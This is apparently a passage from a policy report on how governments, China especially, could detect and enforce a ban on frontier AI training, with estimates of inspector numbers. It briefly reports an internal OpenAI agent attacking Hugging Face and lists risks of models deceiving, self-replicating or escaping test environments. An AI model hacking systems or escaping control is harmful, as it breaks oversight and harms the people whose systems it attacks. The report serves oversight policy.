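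The CAC's notice lists completed filings but not refusals or removals, so it can't show how strict the review is. While approving three services a day, the CAC could also be rejecting ten others, or turning weak applicants away during the informal talks. It does punish companies after launch. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng for breaking its rules on labelling AI content. Both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so large companies are not exempt, at least for this kind of offence.

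### What filing leaves out

By the time the Shanghai company files, it has already finished the training run. The Interim Measures require lawful training data, but officials examine that data only when a product is nearly ready, so the filing system could support a ban on releasing models but not on training them.

The Interim Measures cover only services to the public, so a laboratory could use an unreleased model to automate its own research without telling the CAC. The British superintelligence bill would make such automation a crime. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that Chinese rules cover the output of AI more completely than any other country's, but don't cover agents at all. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI model acting as an agent. A Chinese company in the same position would have broken the law on hacking, but not any filing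 requirement.

The filing rules also may not cover open weights, because they apply to services and publishing a file for others to download isn't clearly a service. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced the delay itself. The government also has reasons to favor open models, which Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes as a hedge against American chip controls and a way to spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. The same piece predicts that Beijing will consider different rules for different levels of risk.

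TC260 addresses dangerous capabilities in its requirements, but mostly as advice. In the general provisions, it tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but the assessment that companies must pass covers the 31 content risks. A model could therefore pass easily even if it were very good at hacking into power stations.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that compulsory assessment before release gives the state a basis for overseeing frontier AI, and that the numerical limits in the 2025 standard show that regulators are willing to limit capability. But those numbers limit the share of bad answers a model may give, which is a poor measure of its ability. The first part of the argument is sound, because thousands of Chinese staff already know how to prepare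 a model for a government test, and officials know how to delay a launch. Adding a hacking test to an existing assessment would be much quicker than creating an assessment from scratch, as long as someone could write and run the test.

### Frameworks without penalties

Chinese officials have thought about frontier risk more than the filing rules suggest. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Version 2.0 covers catastrophic misuse and loss of human control, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as a full account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers see the risks. Version 3.0 adds agents and open-source models, according to Mills. The framework is not law, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has been holding back from new binding rules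 and uses these updates to keep its influence.

A framework can still affect companies, because the same committee writes the standards that the CAC uses to judge filings. A risk named in the framework could be added to the assessment a few years later, but loss of control hasn't been. Even China's standard for responding to AI emergencies barely mentions frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

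The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but adds little to what regulators can do. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power (Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* (2025)). The article also calls for better ethical rules and safety supervision, but Concordia finds no new legal requirement for companies in it. China Daily reports that seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance.

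The leadership's interest in AI risks is growing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. It was unclear what he wanted done about it, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, said that the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of a model. He also wants developers to disclose safety risks and incidents, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Rules on the whole life of a model could cover training, which the filing system does not. The same official promised transition periods and trial schemes with lighter rules to reduce the burden on companies, so lawmakers may be cautious about stopping anyone.

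### Dangerous models on the export list

The closest thing to a Chinese ban on dangerous AI is a set of draft export controls. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the announcement.

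According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would forbid the export of AI that has high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping from a test environment or copying itself. These abilities resemble the precursor abilities in the American and British bills. But the rule would apply only when the technology leaves China, so it would not stop a company from building a model that can copy itself and keeping it in the country.

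Powerful models without those abilities would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model is covered if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance or use. No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October (the highest was about 2 × 10^25), but at least four had more than two trillion weights.

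The limit on weights covers models that the limit on operations misses, because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion weights and uses about 95 billion for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A model of the same size that used every weight for every token would need about 4.3 × 10^26. An inspector can also read the number of weights from the design before training starts, without any chip records. But a developer can just as easily avoid the limit by designing a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

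The top-ten test would not go out of date as algorithms improve, unlike a fixed number of operations. But a ranking can't be applied to an unreleased model, and if ten American models overtook a restricted Chinese one, the Chinese model could become unrestricted without getting any safer. The test suits one of the draft's purposes, which is to protect China's best technology from foreigners.

The rules may change little for open-source developers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that the ministries plan streamlined or automatic licences for open-source AI. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. If they do, the safety rules would have increased the circulation of powerful weights.

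### What the state could use to stop a company

No Chinese law forbids a training run because of its size. Officials would have to use a law written for something else.

| Law or rule | What officials can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Question a provider, order corrections, suspend a service | Only public services |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended in 2025) | Summon managers, impose fines, suspend business, close websites | Needs a breach of a network security duty |
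| Data Security Law (2021) | Suspend business and revoke licences | Needs mishandled data |
| Police inspection rules (2018) | Enter offices and machine rooms, copy records | Aimed at internet and data centre operators' security duties |
| National Security Law (2015) | Review technologies and activities that may affect national security | Very broad, with little public procedure |

Fines alone would be too small to stop a developer. The maximum under the amended Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, according to Lusheng Law Firm's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*. That is about a tenth of the assumed cost of renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations. Suspension is a more serious threat, and so is the police power of entry, which the EU's AI Office doesn't have for training clusters. Police officers who entered a machine room to check its security could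 see how many chips were running and copy the operator's records. The National Security Law would be the most natural basis for a direct order. A company could challenge the order in court, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, shows how fast officials can act. On 2 July 2021, two days after Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review. On 4 July it told app stores to remove the company's app, and on 16 July staff from seven authorities, including the police and the intelligence ministry, entered Didi's offices. By then, a month-long AI training run that started when the review opened would have been about half finished. The CAC also stopped new customers from signing up, but Didi kept serving existing ones throughout. A year later the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan.

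China's government can also exert control over Chinese technology abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that China's state planner led a security review that reversed the deal. An American company that moved its headquarters to avoid a ban would still depend on American chips and customers, but the US government has rarely undone a foreign sale this way.

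Officials also have less public methods. State-backed investors hold small stakes with special rights in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba, state telecoms companies operate many large data centres, and state companies operate the grid. If the leadership wanted to stop a training run at a known site, it could have the electricity cut off.

Companies may also respond to signals before anyone gives an order. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that within weeks of the export draft, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, released models with weaker hacking abilities. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private. The draft may have prompted these decisions, but the companies had other reasons too. Hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Tencent's chief AI scientist had warned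 publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm. Alibaba may prefer to sell access to its model. Z.ai had already reviewed GLM-5.3's security in August, two months before the draft.

### How easy would a stop be?

There is a strong case that China could easily enforce a ban once officials have identified the company. Seven authorities entered Didi's offices together, so separate agencies can act jointly when the leadership wants them to. A Chinese company also can't sue its own government over a punishment and win, as Anthropic did in 2026.

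But someone first has to notice a training run, and responsibility for that is scattered across agencies. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations at a data centre in western China. Planning officials know how much electricity the building uses, the industry ministry's staff may know which chips are in it, and the CAC's office in another province knows about the company's existing chatbot. None of them is responsible for adding up the operations. China's registration of computing resources could help, but it covers data centres better than individual training runs.

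Local officials may not want to find a violation. Cities compete for AI companies with subsidies. For example, Lawfare reports that Beijing's city government offers vouchers for computing power. A city that reported a training run it had helped fund would lose its investment and some of its reputation. The central government has a similar conflict of interest, because the state planner preparing the AI law also promotes the industry, and one of its officials said in November that China would keep encouraging open development. Supporters of the easy-stop view can point out that Beijing has overcome local resistance before, for example over polluting factories, but that took years of inspections by teams sent from the capital, and local officials often restarted the factories after the inspectors left.

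Few of the official tests look for frontier risks. The authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026 out of concern about problems such as leaked data and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAICT has added frontier risks to its own benchmark, but it invites companies to sign up for its assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AI could escape human control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it considers that unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). These priorities are a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, but they leave few people practised in the tests a ban would need.

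Some of the most relevant Chinese work happens outside the government. Concordia's monitoring platform tests models from 15 developers for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes it as the first in China to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Concordia reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold and that its risk scores had risen several times over. The regulators could use these methods and may already read the results. But a monitor without legal powers has the same limits as AISI and can test only the models it can get.

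Chinese regulators could fix the gap in detection with a modest change, requiring companies to file a large training run before starting it, as they now file a chatbot before launch. Local offices could then pass the plans to the CAC, and the police could check the sites under their existing powers. Provincial officials would need engineers who could identify false plans. The leadership would also have to apply the rule to laboratories working for the state and the army. If it stopped one of those laboratories by private instruction, foreign governments would have no public order to check.

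## How many experts would a ban need, and how fast could they be hired?

Chinese officials would need engineers who can spot a false training plan, and the other three governments don't have enough of these engineers. The size of the shortage depends on the ban's design. If the ban kept a dozen companies below a high compute threshold, most of the work would be accounting. A low threshold with many permitted projects would require thousands of inspectors and a good number of people skilled enough to train the models themselves.

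### The case that a ban needs few experts

Supporters of a ban can argue that the state doesn't need to understand AI to stop it. Very few firms can train a frontier model, everybody in the industry knows who they are, and their sites are huge. If the law sets a numerical limit, an auditor only has to compare the logs with it. Company leaders who face 20 years in prison will mostly obey without being watched, and employees will report those who don't. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter, without an inspector on site.

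Few firms train models at today's frontier, but many more could train models below it. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025. Renting the chips for a 10^25 run costs about $14 million at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Thousands of companies could afford that, though most lack the skill or see no profit in it. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, the chips cost $1.4 million, which a start-up or a university department could afford. The law has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, so the number of firms it covers grows every year.

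An agency would also have to review applications for exemptions, for example by judging whether a model submitted as a drug-design tool really is one. If it received 200 applications a year and each took two specialists two weeks, it would need about 18 specialists working on them full-time. The Cyberspace Administration of China clears applications much faster, but it relies largely on the companies' own assessments.

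The chemical weapons treaty shows what auditors can do with a clear rule. Its members declare the factories that handle certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. Its report on 2024 describes 200 industrial inspections (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration in 108 of them and found issues that needed further attention in only 11. If AI inspections went the same way, about 19 in 20 would need only a careful person with a checklist.

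When one member exports a listed chemical to another, both must declare the transfer if it is large enough. The same report records discrepancies in 567 of 807 such transfers. Most probably had innocent causes, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. A register of AI chips would produce the same kind of mismatch between sellers' and buyers' records, and a smuggler's false entry would look like any other mismatch until somebody investigated it.

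Disputes over AI would also be harder than disputes over chemicals. Few chemical firms would gain much by fighting an inspector. An AI developer accused of splitting one training run into three would hire the best engineers available to testify that the runs were separate projects, and the state would need witnesses of similar quality. It might need them in only a few cases a year, but those cases would determine whether developers could evade the threshold by splitting runs.

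### What penalties and whistleblowers can do

Prison terms work best on people with something to lose. They would deter the head of a listed company, and probably its chief engineer, but would be much less likely to deter a group working abroad or a project that its own government had approved.

Whistleblowers could reveal a training run that no satellite or meter would find. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report a catastrophic danger only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. Under a ban, older California laws would protect more people, because they cover any employee who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. In Europe, the AI Office has a reporting channel for people who work in the industry, according to Forkast.

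Employees can report a violation only if they know about it. An engineer who looks after one cluster might see a job running on 2,000 chips without knowing that four other clusters are working on the same model. Perhaps only five people in the company would know that, and a company that planned to cheat would choose them carefully. Rewards could still persuade them to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. It received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people, so an agency that invites tips needs staff to read them.

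### Nuclear and chemical inspectorates

Three existing inspectorates show how much the number of staff depends on how often they visit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. In 2024 it had about 2,800 staff for 94 reactors at 54 sites, although many of the staff worked on other things, such as nuclear waste and medical isotopes.

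The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022), its safeguards department had about 870 staff, of whom about 275 regularly inspected sites. In 2021 these inspectors spent 14,600 days in the field, or just over 50 days each, on more than 1,300 sites. The number of sites has changed little since. In 2024 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field verifications, according to the IAEA.

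The OPCW has 5,072 industrial sites to inspect and inspects about one in 25 each year. It concentrates on the dangerous ones, visiting 39 per cent of those that handle the most lethal chemicals and 3 per cent of ordinary chemical plants. Its industrial inspections took 2,223 inspector-days in 2024, which would require about 43 people if each did as many inspection days a year as an IAEA inspector.

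Koopmanschap and Barten cite worldwide estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The table applies each pattern to these estimates, though no single government would have to cover all the sites.

| Pattern | Inspection | Inspectors for sites above 10 MW | Inspectors for sites above 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | At least two inspectors based at each site | 670 to 2,650 | 20,000 to 60,000 |
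| IAEA | About 11 inspector-days per site each year | 70 to 290 | 2,200 to 6,500 |
| OPCW | About one site in 25 each year | 3 to 11 | 80 to 250 |

The OPCW's inspection pattern would be useless against a month-long training run, and even the IAEA's would probably miss one. If two inspectors spread 11 inspector-days over five or six surprise visits a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within a particular 29-day run is about 35 to 40 per cent. To guarantee a visit during every such run, inspectors would have to come 13 times a year, which would take about 170 inspectors for 335 sites. An operator could still pause the job during a visit, so inspectors would also need to check the logs.

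The IAEA can manage with few visits because it leaves equipment behind. Its cameras record between inspections, and its inspectors close containers with metal seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. An AI inspectorate could also put seals on the power switches of racks that a company had been ordered to turn off. The seals would be cheap, and a guard with a week's training could check them, but they can't show what a working chip is computing.

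### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on it. Inspectors can also weigh the nuclear material at a site and compare the amount with what should be there. A data centre has no such traces once its operator has wiped the disks, and a month on a forbidden run does not change a chip.

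Both international bodies also depend on governments to let them in. Any OPCW member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the accused country can't refuse unless three quarters of the executive council votes to block the request. No member has made such a demand since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of the more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents the government declared, but they could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and they went on documenting chemical attacks. More inspectors would not have helped the IAEA in Iran, where it stopped all field work in February because of the fighting and had since made one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station, according to its June 2026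 statement (IAEA, 2026).

A national AI inspectorate would have an advantage over the IAEA at home, because it could enter sites with the police and a warrant. Abroad, and perhaps at its own country's military laboratories, it could not force entry, just as the IAEA cannot. The problem the IAEA had in Syria would arise everywhere, because checking every registered cluster reveals little about unregistered ones.

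### What the published estimates cover

Pour Demain recommends 160 staff by 2030, which would more than double the two most relevant teams at the EU's AI Office. Christoph reports the figure without the calculation behind it. If 20 developers had models in the most heavily regulated category, 160 people would be eight per developer, which sounds reasonable for reading documents and commissioning tests. The office can now inspect a company's premises to check AI products such as chatbots, but not to search a training cluster, so the figure probably includes no staff for such searches.

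The best-documented estimate is for the American testing centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, listed the tasks that the government's 2025 AI plan gives the centre and estimated the staff costs for each. It put the total at $84 million a year for all the tasks and $26 million for a minimal version, compared with about $15 million now. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. IFP adds 10 per cent to staff costs for overheads, then 10 per cent of that total for contracts and 8 per cent for computing. On these assumptions, $84 million would pay for about 185 people and $26 million for about 57.

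The computing share of the larger budget is about $5.7 million. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating a 29-hour sample of a month-long run on 10,000 chips would cost $580,000, so the centre could afford about ten such checks if it did no other computing. IFP also assumes that tests will last for many years with little updating. But models already score close to the maximum on AISI's narrow cyber suite, which suggests that tests will need replacing sooner.

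Congress is considering much less. The White House asked for $27 million for the next financial year. According to Transformer, a House bill would authorise $20 million, the most the chamber's rules allow, and an unintroduced draft would authorise $100 million. All these figures are for a centre that tests models and writes standards, but a ban would also need inspectors.

The next table is a rough estimate for a country with 20 frontier training sites and 130 other large data centres. It assumes the IAEA's 52 field days per inspector, which is cautious because domestic inspectors would travel less.

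| Work | Staff | Of whom AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models, judging applications, revising the threshold | 100 | 100 |
| Two resident inspectors at each training site | 40 | 40 |
| Thirteen visits a year by two people to each other data centre | 65 | 5 |
| Disputed findings and court cases | 20 | 10 |
| Chip records, tips, lawyers, managers and support | 125 | 0 |
| Total | 350 | 155 |

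With IFP's cost assumptions, this agency would cost about $160 million a year, as much as renting the chips for 11 runs of 10^25 operations. The OPCW (2025) budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. The agency's cost would be small for a rich government, which would find 195 of the staff among accountants, data-centre technicians and former police officers. The other 155, the specialists, would be hard to hire. The supporters' argument is therefore right about most of the jobs in a high-threshold ban, but the rest of the staff would depend on the specialists' work.

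### How fast could a government hire them?

AISI is the best test of how fast a government can hire these experts. When the British government set up its forerunner in June 2023, the responsible department employed one researcher with several years' experience of frontier AI. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026. Net of departures, it grew by just under three a month throughout. At that rate, a new agency would need about four and a half years to reach 155 specialists. An agency that started with 30, roughly what the American testing centre might have, would still need nearly four years.

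Higher pay might speed up hiring, but pay is only part of the problem. IFP's salary figure is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and the government would need special authority to pay senior researchers more. Leading laboratories advertise research jobs at well over $300,000, not counting shares. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, describes other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion rules frustrate good people. Security clearance is slow, and it can exclude experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from classified discussions. Recruiters who can't see a candidate's name, or who must ask everyone the same questions, may miss the few people with a rare skill.

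AISI piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping its interview standards. American agencies can borrow university researchers and staff from other departments for limited periods, although IFP calls these arrangements piecemeal. Training inspectors who mainly check records would not take long. The OPCW trains its recruits, who are already specialists, for 12 weeks.

A ban that closed frontier projects would also leave some of the people who ran them needing work, which would make government salaries more attractive to them. Some would want to help because they had left their companies over safety, while others would blame the agency for the loss of their jobs. The government would have to hire them anyway, with rules on shareholdings and on investigating former employers. It should also decide in advance how much an industry background matters, to avoid another dismissal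 like that of Collin Burns.

If the ban lasted, the agency would have trouble keeping its knowledge. Nobody would be training frontier models, so its experts would slowly forget how, and their successors would never have done it. The OPCW has this problem now that its members have destroyed their declared chemical weapons. It has rehired former inspectors, recorded the knowledge of those about to leave, and in October 2024 practised verification work that it had not done for more than ten years. To stay competent, an AI agency might have to train large models itself in a secure facility, which would be awkward to explain to the public.

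### Who could stand in for government inspectors?

Private firms could supply auditors much faster than a government could hire them. Under the September accord with the White House, six companies are already hiring auditors. California's law makes large developers disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. According to Transformer, an American draft that has not been introduced would go further by requiring frontier developers to engage an auditor licensed by the US testing centre, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. A ban would have to require regulators to act on auditors' findings.

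The usual objection to private auditors is that the company they audit pays them. Financial auditors are paid the same way, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect them. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it examined, though it picks the riskier ones. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy this at little cost if there were enough qualified auditors to assign at random.

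Evaluators embedded in AI laboratories learn more than visiting auditors can, but the company sets their terms and can end the arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this dependence by using civil servants as resident inspectors, who work inside the plants every day. It recovers nearly all its budget from industry fees, charging more than $300 for each hour of staff time. An AI agency could do the same, but a total ban would leave no licensed developers to charge, so the fees would have to come from data centres or chip sales.

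Auditors and embedded evaluators come from the same small pool as the agency's own specialists. If METR places two researchers at a laboratory, they are not available to the state. Accounting firms and data-centre engineers add people, but mostly for work that was already easy to staff.

AI systems could save the most labour. A model can read a month of job records from 10,000 chips overnight and list the hundred entries that look unusual. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a programme to find uses for AI in inspection, partly because of a growing workload and strained budgets. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements like this depend increasingly on voluntary contributions. A national agency would have to pay for its own tools, because a company under investigation should not supply the software that examines it.

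The agency would need a model that was useful for checking records but still legal under the ban, and it would have to run that model on its own machines. A developer that knew which model the agency used could keep adjusting its records until they passed that model's checks. Because a defence lawyer can't cross-examine a model, one of the 155 specialists would have to find any discrepancy the model flagged in the records before the case reached court, and then explain it to a judge.
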